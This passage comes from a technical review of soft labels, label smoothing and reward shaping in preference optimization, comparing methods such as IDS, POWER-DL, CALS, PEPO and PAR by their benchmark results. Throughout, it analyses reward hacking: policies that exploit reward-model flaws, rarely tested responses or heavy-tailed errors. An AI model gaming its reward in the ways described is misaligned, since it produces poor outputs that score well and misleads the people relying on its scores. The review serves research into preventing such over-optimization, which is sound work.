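The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On Mistral, DP3O scored 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for distilled DPO. On Llama, DP3O scored 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for DPO and 17.3% for distilled DPO. Without the length correction, DP3O did slightly worse than DPO on Llama.

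One experiment compared soft and hard labels in iterative DPO. The soft version kept the reward model's probabilities, while the hard version rounded them to 0 or 1. Both used the same kind of reward model and the same procedure for generating responses. After three rounds, the average win rate was 74.3% with soft labels and 72.7% with hard ones. Replacing the reward model with the policy's implicit reward, while keeping hard labels, lowered the average to 66.8%. In this experiment, changing the teacher affected the win rate much more than softening the labels did.

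## Labels that are updated during training

A reward model can give each pair its own soft label, but the label's reliability depends on the evidence behind it. If raters tested a response only once, the reward model may have memorized the result. Some methods therefore keep updating the labels during training, aiming to soften them mainly where there is little evidence.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Raters compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. Response 1 wins about 73% of the thousand comparisons, so the reward model learns a margin close to the correct value of 1. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the hard-label loss is lowest when response 3's reward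 is infinitely higher than response 1's. A policy optimized for that reward without a KL penalty always chooses response 3, even though it has the least evidence behind it.

The risk grows with the number of rarely tested responses. If ten responses like response 3 each face response 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

Constant smoothing makes the error finite but doesn't remove it. With ε = 0.1, response 3 ends 2.20 above response 1, and response 1 ends only 0.78 above response 2, so response 3 still ranks first. Using vote shares as labels doesn't help either, because a comparison with only one vote still gets a label of 0 or 1.

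A standard statistical remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each reward, with a larger penalty for responses that raters rarely compared. But an infinite reward stays infinite after a finite penalty, and Zhu and colleagues note that the right penalty is hard to compute for a neural network.

Stopping training early can work well. After one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about 461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and 1 for response 3. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason developers get good results when they train reward models for only one or two epochs. But the score depends on how many times raters compared a response as well as on how good it is. A response that won all ten of its comparisons would score 10, far below one that won 731 out of 1,000.

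### Iterative Data Smoothing

Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) updates the reward model and its labels in turn. The label y of each recorded winner starts at 1. In each epoch, the reward model trains on the current labels, and then every label moves part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

y ← (1 − γ)y + γσ(h)

Here γ is the share of the label that the model's prediction replaces. Suppose γ is 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.9 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.93. If the probability is 0.6, the label falls to 0.72. If it is 0.2, the label falls to 0.44 and now favours the recorded loser.

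The method depends on how fast a pair's margin moves relative to its labels. The margin moves faster when the pair has more comparisons, while γ alone sets the speed of the labels. With a thousand comparisons, the margin approaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. With a single comparison, the label falls to the model's initial prediction of 0.5 before the margin has grown, which leaves little to push the margin further. The method therefore needs a γ that moves labels more slowly than the margins of frequently compared pairs but faster than the margins of rarely compared ones.

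In the three-response example, response 1's reward rises to about 0.5, response 2's falls to about −0.5 and response 3's stays near 0, so response 1 ranks first even if it lost to response 3. But response 3 ranks above response 2 despite being no better. IDS gives a response with few comparisons a middling score, whereas a pessimistic method would give it a low one.

Zhu and colleagues first tested IDS in a simulation based on this example, with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 possible responses. The loss on the true preferences eventually rose under ordinary training, and also with the allowance for uncertainty, but with IDS it fell and then levelled off. They then computed the optimal policy for each learned reward at many strengths of the KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, only the IDS policy reached the best true reward, while the others over-optimized. They ran a single random seed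 and say the results depend heavily on which comparisons the simulation draws, so the test shows that IDS can prevent the failure but doesn't measure how often it does.

The language-model test used a policy of 125 million parameters and reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. A reward model of 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data by sampling from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with IDS kept falling. For each method, PPO then optimized a policy against the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary training but continued to rise with IDS. On Reddit summaries, the reward models differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies differed clearly in true reward.

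Training of the ordinary reward models also stopped at their best point, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding overtraining. But IDS probably produces smaller margins, and because all the policies had the same KL coefficient, smaller margins could have slowed the policy's movement away from the reference policy. Without a plot of true reward against KL divergence, we can't tell whether IDS gave the policy a better reward or only slowed this movement.

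IDS also used a validation set with trustworthy labels. At the end of each epoch, the researchers restored the checkpoint that had performed best on this set so far, because they found that bad labels in one epoch could damage the model. Ordinary training did not include these repeated corrections.

More fundamentally, IDS corrects random errors but not systematic ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they address only the variance of the preference data and that bias may also contribute to over-optimization. Suppose a reward model has learned from thousands of pairs that longer answers win. When a short answer wins, the model may give it a probability of only 0.2, and the update then moves the label toward the longer answer, erasing a comparison that could have helped correct the bias.

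### What happens if the updates continue

Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations for IDS have only one equilibrium, where all rewards are equal and every label is 1/2. They argue that this does little harm in practice because the margins of well-tested pairs come close to their correct values long before the labels decay.

The theorem depends on a simplification in its equations, which use a single label value for all comparisons of a pair, including those the favoured response lost. Suppose response a wins 80% of its comparisons with response b and the model has learned this. Setting every winner's label to 0.8 lowers the average label for a to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Once the model has learned 0.68, the next update lowers the average to 0.61, and further updates move it towards 0.5.

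In the published update rule, each comparison keeps its own label, and the decay to 1/2 no longer follows. When b wins, the label for a starts at 0 and rises towards the prediction, which offsets the fall in the other labels. If gradient descent acts directly on the margin, starting from zero, the labels and the prediction meet at a margin of

h* = k(f − σ(h*))

where f is the share of comparisons that a won and k is the speed of the margin divided by the speed of the labels. Since k is proportional to the number of comparisons, the final margin depends on the amount of evidence. The table assumes that k is 0.1 for a single comparison.

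| Comparisons | Won by a | Final margin | Final label for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.72 |

This is close to how a soft label should behave. A single win barely counts, a hundred straight wins count for a lot, and a thousand mixed results give almost the correct margin of 1. In this idealized case, decay towards 1/2 happens only if something else keeps moving the predictions towards a tie.

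Regularization can supply such a force, as research on self-distillation shows. In self-distillation, a model's predictions become the training targets for a new model of the same design. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse this for regression. In each round, they choose the function with the smallest regularization penalty that fits the current targets within a fixed tolerance. Any set of targets is a sum of patterns across the training examples, and each fit multiplies the strength of a pattern by

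d / (c + d)

where d is larger for patterns that the penalty favours, typically smooth ones, and c reflects the strength of the regularization. If c stays at 1, a pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its strength in each fit and a pattern with d = 1 keeps 50%. After the original fit and four rounds of self-distillation, the first has 59% of its strength left and the second has 3%.

The early rounds can therefore improve a model by removing noise. Later rounds also remove patterns the model needs, so it underfits. Eventually the targets become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to zero. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, zero means a tie, which corresponds to a label of 1/2.

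The theory covers squared-error regression with a fresh model in every round, whereas IDS keeps training one network with cross-entropy. The theory still suggests that if thousands of pairs share a preference for long answers, a reward model would probably keep that preference through many rounds, while rare exceptions would fade first.

Underfitting need not lower accuracy. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) treats the rounds as averaging predictions over similar examples. In its model, a classifier reaches 100% accuracy if the correct label is more common than each wrong label by a large enough margin. The required margin shrinks with every round, so more rounds let the classifier tolerate more wrong labels. This is consistent with the collapse that Mobahi and colleagues describe, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. But a policy also responds to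 the size of the reward differences, which can shrink while accuracy is perfect.

When labels are very noisy, it can help to move the target from the given label past the model's own prediction. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) mix the given label with the teacher's prediction and find that the best weight on the prediction can exceed 1, which makes the weight on the given label negative. With a weight of 1.2, if the teacher gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.6, the target is 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.52. They prove the result for regularized linear regression and observe the same effect in classifiers with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. IDS never moves a label past the model's prediction, because γ is at most 1.

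### Bad responses that look good, and good ones that look bad

Too little data can also make a good response look bad. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking, both caused by chance errors in sparse data. In Type I, a poor response wins a rare comparison and the policy learns to prefer it. In Type II, a good response loses a rare comparison and the policy learns to avoid it, even if the starting model already produced it. This definition of reward hacking is narrower than usual because it excludes flaws that would remain with unlimited data.

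Their analysis shows that finite margins don't prevent Type I reward hacking. In the three-response example, DPO, IPO and SimPO still fail with a probability of at least 10% when the policy's internal scores for the responses can differ by at most 1. In one version, the best policy under this limit chooses the good response 58% of the time, and one wrong label reduces this to 42%. The same argument applies to conservative DPO in that version, because any label above 0.5 pushes the poor response's score to its upper limit.

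Their method, POWER-DL, has a separate remedy for each type. POWER is the training objective, and DL stands for dynamic labels. POWER drops the reference policy and computes the margin from the average log-probability per token:

h = β[ log π(w)/|w| − log π(l)/|l| + 1/|w| − 1/|l| ]

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. It also adds a term that keeps the winning responses probable. Rashidinejad and Tian derive this objective by looking for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. They prove that the result competes with the best policy the data cover well. In their three-response examples, POWER avoids the Type I failure but not the Type II failure.

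Dynamic labels address Type II. Rashidinejad and Tian work out which label would make the gradient for a pair zero at the model's current prediction, and then move the label gradually towards it:

y ← (1 − γ)y + γ(σ(h) − f(l)) / (f(w) − f(l))

Here f(w) and f(l) are the shares of comparisons that w and l won. If w won 80% of them and the model has learned this, the fraction equals 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the labels stay hard and the estimate doesn't decay. For a pair with few comparisons, the label reaches the model's prediction first, and training on that pair nearly stops.

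In the experiments, the researchers set f(w) to 1 and f(l) to 0 because each pair had only one label, which makes the rule the same as in IDS. IDS pulls doubtful labels towards 0.5 because a new reward model initially has no preference, but a policy trained with POWER starts with the preferences of the initial model. If that model prefers response a to response b with 80% probability and a single rater chooses b, the label for b drifts from 1 towards 0.2, and the policy keeps most of its original preference.

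The tests used Llama 3 8B with two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the "base" settings, the responses came from the dataset. In the "instruct" settings, the initial model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts.

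| Setting | DPO | Conservative DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 8.5 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9 / 29.6 | 42.3 / 34.4 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5 / 13.3 | 21.1 / 11.4 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2 / 38.4 | 45.0 / 39.5 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

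POWER-DL's largest gains over DPO, both in the first row, are 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Most of this improvement comes from the POWER objective, which gained 11.1 and 9.0 points on its own, while dynamic labels added 2.0 and 2.5. Across the four settings, dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 to 3.5 on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, they added 0.1 to 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 to 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The gains from dynamic labels are modest but appear in all eight settings on both benchmarks.

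Conservative DPO, which uses constant smoothing, was less reliable. It scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in four of the eight settings and lower in the other four, by as much as 5.1 points. The researchers tuned both β and ε for conservative DPO, so this comparison is fairer to it than most.

Dynamic labels may have helped for a different reason than the one the theory gives. The theory concerns raters whose single choice may go the wrong way by chance. In the instruct settings, a reward model always marked its highest-scoring response as the winner, so chance didn't affect the choice, yet dynamic labels helped about as much. The labels may also have changed very little. In the UltraFeedback base setting, γ was 0.1 and training lasted two epochs. If each label changes once per epoch, it is still at least 0.9 when the model sees the pair a second time. The labels could instead be acting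 as a mild general restraint. The researchers didn't test this possibility by adding dynamic labels to plain DPO or reporting distances from the initial model.

Type II hacking should damage what the initial model already does well, so scores on other tasks are a more direct test. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the initial HelpSteer2 base model scored 37.1%. SimPO lowered this to 23.4%, POWER to 35.3% and POWER-DL to 36.5%. POWER therefore prevented most of the damage without dynamic labels. In the two instruct settings, adding dynamic labels changed the score by half a point or less. For the UltraFeedback base setting, the paper's table gives POWER-DL and another method, ROPO, identical scores on all eight tasks. This is probably a copying error, so those scores can't be used to judge the effect of dynamic labels.

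### How much smoothing is best

IDS and POWER-DL move labels towards a prediction but don't say how soft a label ought to be. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If a share q of raters prefers a response, the ideal gradient would use q as the label. The expected squared error in the gradient is smallest when

ε = 2q(1 − q)

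This gives 0.18 when 90% of raters agree and 0.42 when 70% do. At 70% agreement, smoothing reduces the squared error in the label from 0.21 to 0.034. To maximize the chance of matching the ideal gradient exactly, the best ε is instead the share of raters in the minority, which is 0.1 and 0.3 in these cases.

These values are for one comparison considered alone, and Huang and colleagues say the result is difficult to extend to larger batches. A simple case shows how the answer changes. If m similar comparisons have the same q and push the model in the same direction, averaging them reduces the variance but not the bias, and the best value becomes

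ε = 2v / (m(1 − 4v) + 4v), where v = q(1 − q)

For q = 0.7, the best ε falls from 0.42 with one comparison to 0.17 with ten and 0.025 with a hundred. Strong smoothing therefore helps only when there is little other evidence on the same question, which supports the idea of softening labels according to coverage.

Since q is unknown for any single pair, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS) estimates ε for groups of pairs. It groups the pairs by the model's confidence and counts how often the model's choice contradicts the label in each group. If the two disagree on 25% of the pairs where the model's confidence is about 90%, every pair in that group gets ε = 0.25. The counts need no extra passes through the model, and ε stays below 0.5, so the method can't reverse a label.

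CALS and constant smoothing compress different preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a true preference of p above 0.5 becomes p² + (1 − p)². The table gives the corresponding margins.

| True preference | Correct margin | Constant smoothing, ε = 0.1 | CALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.90 |

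Unlike constant smoothing, CALS mainly shrinks weak preferences, which could make a length bias harder to exploit. In the earlier example of raters who slightly prefer longer answers, a wrong answer needed about 1,130 extra tokens to outscore a correct one with hard labels and 650 with constant smoothing. With CALS, it would need nearly 4,900, though no experiment has tested this prediction. However, genuine but weak preferences almost disappear.

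CALS doesn't measure coverage directly. A model can be confident about a type of response that raters hardly tested, and the label stays nearly hard if that response's group has few contradictions overall. The counts also become misleading over many epochs, because a network that memorizes its training labels stops contradicting them. Training for only one or two epochs avoided most of this problem.

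The researchers trained two open language models, Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, on the UltraFeedback and Orca datasets. GPT-4 and a reward model both preferred the CALS policies' responses to the DPO policies'. With Zephyr-7B, they also compared CALS with DPO using constant smoothing at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, and CALS won each time. The starting value of ε made little difference. They didn't check whether the policies had moved equally far from the reference.

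### Using coverage without changing the labels

A method can also account for thin evidence while keeping the labels hard. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each. To generate text, their method, PEPO, takes the lowest probability any policy assigns to each response, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose there are three policies and a bad response wins its only comparison. That label affects only the policy trained on it, so the response's probability might rise to 0.9 under that policy and stay at 0.3 under the other two. PEPO would then use 0.3 before rescaling.

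The same rule does not protect against Type II errors. If a good response loses its only comparison and one policy lowers its probability to 0.01, PEPO uses 0.01. Dynamic labels would keep the response's probability close to its original value, so the two approaches could complement each other.

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often AlpacaEval 2's judge preferred each policy to its starting model. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply. With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. At its best epoch it reached 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for a version of DPO with a stronger penalty on divergence. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best policy. IDS chooses its reward models by a similar measure, so the checkpoint it selects may not be the best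 one for training a policy.

PEPO's guarantee applies only when the model can treat every prompt and response separately. Using too many policies lowered performance because each had less data. PEPO also has to run several policies to produce each response, and it doesn't yield a single model that developers could train further. Updating the labels takes much less computation and produces one ordinary model.

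## Optimizing a policy against a softened reward

Softer labels can improve a policy only if the changes they make to the rewards also change the optimized policy. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, so shrinking all rewards by the same factor has the same effect as increasing β by that factor.

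Uneven changes to the rewards also don't affect best-of-n sampling, as long as the rewards stay in the same order. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method remains optimal if the learned reward is any strictly increasing function of the true one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, also cancels uniform shrinkage. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one relative to its group:

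advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Halving all the rewards halves both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so the score doesn't change. If the developer applies the KL penalty separately from the score, shrinking all the rewards equally doesn't act like a larger β.

Softening adds something new only if it changes the relative sizes of the reward differences. For best-of-n, it has to change the ranking of the responses.

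### A policy with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1. The reference policy gives an ordinary response 60% of the time, a good one 39% of the time, and an exploit 1% of the time. The exploit is a poor response that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. Their learned rewards are 0, 2 and 7. The table gives the optimal policy for these rewards, for the same rewards halved, and for a version in which no response can score more than ln 9 (about 2.20) above the ordinary one.

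| Rewards | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 7 (as learned) | 4% | 20% | 76% | 3.04 |
| 0, 1, 3.5 (halved) | 30% | 53% | 17% | 0.43 |
| 0, 2, 2.20 (capped) | 17% | 81% | 2.5% | 0.40 |

The halved and capped rewards move the policy about equally far from the reference, but capping gives far more good responses and far fewer exploits. Raising β to about 6.6 would also bring the exploit down to 2.5%, but the good response would then reach only 46%. The cap does better because it removes most of the exploit's advantage and leaves the good response's advantage intact.

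A label of 0.9 sets a target reward gap of ln 9. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 limits gaps to this size, but it also compresses smaller ones. If raters had compared the good response and the exploit each with the ordinary response many times, the compression formula would give rewards of 0 for the ordinary response, 1.42 for the good one and 2.19 for the exploit. The policy would then give the good response 70% of the time and the exploit 3.9%.

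This protection weakens as β falls, because the capped exploit still scores slightly higher than the good response. The exploit's share is 16% at β = 0.1 and 57% at β = 0.05. A lower cap can protect better. If reward gaps are capped at 0.41, the limit implied by the 40–60% clamping in *Constitutional AI*, the good response and the exploit get the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 39 to 1 at any β. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the good response 95% of the time and the exploit 2.4%. But such a low cap would also give a good response and an excellent one the same reward.

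Halving the rewards or capping them at 2.20 does not help best-of-n sampling. With 100 samples, the exploit appears at least once 63% of the time, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

GRPO benefits from the cap in some groups but not in others. In a group with two ordinary responses, two good ones and one exploit, the original rewards give the good responses an advantage of −0.08, so training slightly discourages them. Capped rewards give them 0.75, close to the exploit's 0.94. But once the policy writes mostly good responses, a typical group might contain four good ones and one exploit. The exploit then gets an advantage of 2 and the good responses get −0.5, whether the exploit has its original reward of 7 or the capped reward of 2.20, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even a small lead.

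### Exploits outside the training pairs

A softened label limits an exploit's reward only if raters compared the exploit with another response, and optimization often finds exploits they never compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses over-optimization as a mismatch between two sets of responses. The reward model is trained on responses from the starting model but scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the first set is generally not the one that best fits the second, unless the network can represent human preferences exactly.

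Suppose raters never compared the exploit in the three-response example with another response, and it scores 7 because it is extremely long. The reward model learned a mild preference for length from pairs in which 70% of raters chose the longer answer, and extrapolated it far beyond those pairs. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin on the training pairs from 0.85 to 0.66, so the exploit's reward falls in the same proportion, from 7 to about 5.5. The good response's reward, learned from a stronger preference, falls from 2 to 1.42. The exploit then has a 52% probability under the policy. A larger β has the same effect as shrinking all the rewards by one factor. If that factor also lowered the good response's reward to 1.42, the exploit's probability would be 39%. Smoothing does worse here because it shrinks strong preferences most.

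Ackermann et al. correct the mismatch by retraining the reward model during policy optimization. They weight each original pair by how much more probable its two responses have become under the current policy. In the example, the policy with halved rewards produces a pair of one good response and one exploit about 23 times as often as the reference policy, so that pair would get a weight of about 23. The method needs no new labels, and it did better than standard PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task. But reweighting can't add information about an exploit that appears in none of the pairs.

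### Errors that a KL penalty doesn't contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It proves that a KL penalty can completely fail to protect against these errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, then for any average reward you choose, some policy reaches it while staying as close to the reference policy as you like.

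Suppose the reference policy produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the probability of a reward above 100,000 from one in a quadrillion to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0024 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, raising it to one in 10,000 would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore get a huge average reward from very rare exploits. Its true quality stays about the same because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time.

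By contrast, Kwa et al. prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The rewards for 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts by Llama 7B Chat mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so worse exploits may exist.

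Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, unless their reward models had different tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so the largest errors tend to occur on bad responses. A reward model that overvalues length would have this problem.

Bounding the reward of every response rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't multiply any response's probability by more than e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion stays below one in 45,000. Soft labels don't guarantee this, because they limit margins only on the training pairs. The bound also has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward makes the result worse, because the policy then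 gains little from further reward and can reduce its KL penalty by returning to the reference policy's quality.

Bounding the reward can itself misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent's profits and losses may be truly heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to keep losses from growing once they pass the clipping threshold.

### Bounding the reward after training

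Several researchers have kept the hard labels and changed the reward model's output instead. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a response that would be good enough. They derive the formula by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to this reference response. The new reward is nearly linear well below r_ref and levels off above it.

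Suppose two responses would beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the original rewards multiply the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while the log-sigmoid rewards multiply them by only 1.01. Label smoothing also compresses this difference, but unlike the log-sigmoid, it compresses large negative margins just as much, which weakens the penalty for very bad responses.

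The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one measure and 99% on the other. The original rewards have the same sum for both responses, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

To test this, the researchers trained 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 policy at several strengths of the KL penalty. For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, r_ref was the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses. A prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the results.

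The transformed reward gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, for each goal separately and for the two combined. When the researchers combined the original rewards, performance fell at high KL divergence. Uniform shrinkage can't explain an improvement at the same KL divergence, so this is good evidence that compressing high rewards can change which responses training makes more likely. The larger reward model may share some errors with the smaller ones because it was trained on the same data, but the PaLM 2 judge doesn't have that problem.

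In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. The reward equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one from the starting model. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and compared PAR with seven other methods. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, judged by DeepSeek-V3, for PAR, five of the alternatives and the unchanged reward.

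| Reward used for PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% |
| From a reward model with the averaged weights of five models | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

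The policy trained on the unchanged reward collapsed into nonsense. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". PAR prevented this, but the results in the table also depend heavily on the reward's scale. At any moment in training, standardizing the reward and rescaling it between its minimum and maximum are both linear changes, so they differ only in scale and in an added constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. Yet one scored near zero and the other came close to PAR. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the unchanged reward. Much of PAR's advantage over the unchanged reward could therefore come from its smaller scale.

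PAR's curved shape seems to matter over longer runs. In a second epoch, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling and with averaged weights, but stayed high with PAR. Fu et al. also found that the reward model's preference probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 but became unreliable above that, where PAR flattens the reward.

The KL coefficient was too small for the bound to have worked by limiting the optimal policy. A response with a preference probability of 0.99 gets a PAR reward only 0.09 higher than one with 0.90. Dividing that difference by the coefficient, 0.005, gives 18, so the optimal policy would still multiply the odds of the first response over the second by about 66 million. The benefit must come from the bound's effect on the training process. Fu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future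 reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and those errors distort the policy's updates.

Their experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data fit this explanation. With PPO and the unchanged reward, the win rate of a Gemma 2 9B policy fell to zero, and a Llama 3.1 8B policy also collapsed. PAR kept both stable. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama, the win rate with GRPO fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unchanged reward and ended near 0.62 with PAR, while DPO reached about 0.74. For Qwen3 4B, GRPO did slightly better without PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the choice of when to stop training matters less.

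### Softening the selection

Ordinary best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their sizes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead draws n responses from the reference policy and selects one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). This approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero, and sampling from the reference policy as β becomes very large. As n grows with β fixed, the method approaches the optimal policy for a KL penalty of strength β. Because the selection probabilities depend only on r/β, halving the rewards is equivalent to doubling β here too.

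The paper's error bound shows a practical advantage of bounded rewards. If the rewards span a range R, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(R/2β) / n

With β = 1 and a range of 7, the bound requires about 2,700 samples to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. Capping the range at ln 9 reduces this to 18.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested soft selection as a defence against over-optimization. For a synthetic experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the responses with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary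 best-of-n once n reached around 50.

They also trained reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. Over-optimization still occurred in runs with noisy labels, and a well-chosen temperature prevented it. If the noise consists of random flips, it resembles label smoothing with ε = 0.25, so the over-optimization in those runs is indirect evidence that strong softening isn't enough to prevent it. Choosing the right n for ordinary best-of-n also prevented over-optimization. Both choices require some true scores or a search over settings.

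Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. A language model judged how harmless the answers were. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse as n grew, and soft selection reduced the decline, but the differences were small, with all scores between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. Their theory also favours soft selection only when the reward model is wrong, and gives ordinary best-of-n the better guarantee when the reward model is accurate.

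Both teams convert each reward to its percentile among many responses before selecting. Percentiles depend only on order, so smoothed labels would change the outcome only by changing how the reward model ranks responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses a form of best-of-n that is pessimistic about the reward. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with this method it kept improving.

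### When rewards become too similar

Softening can also make rewards too similar for the policy to learn quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among responses the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

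(reward variance)^(−1/3)

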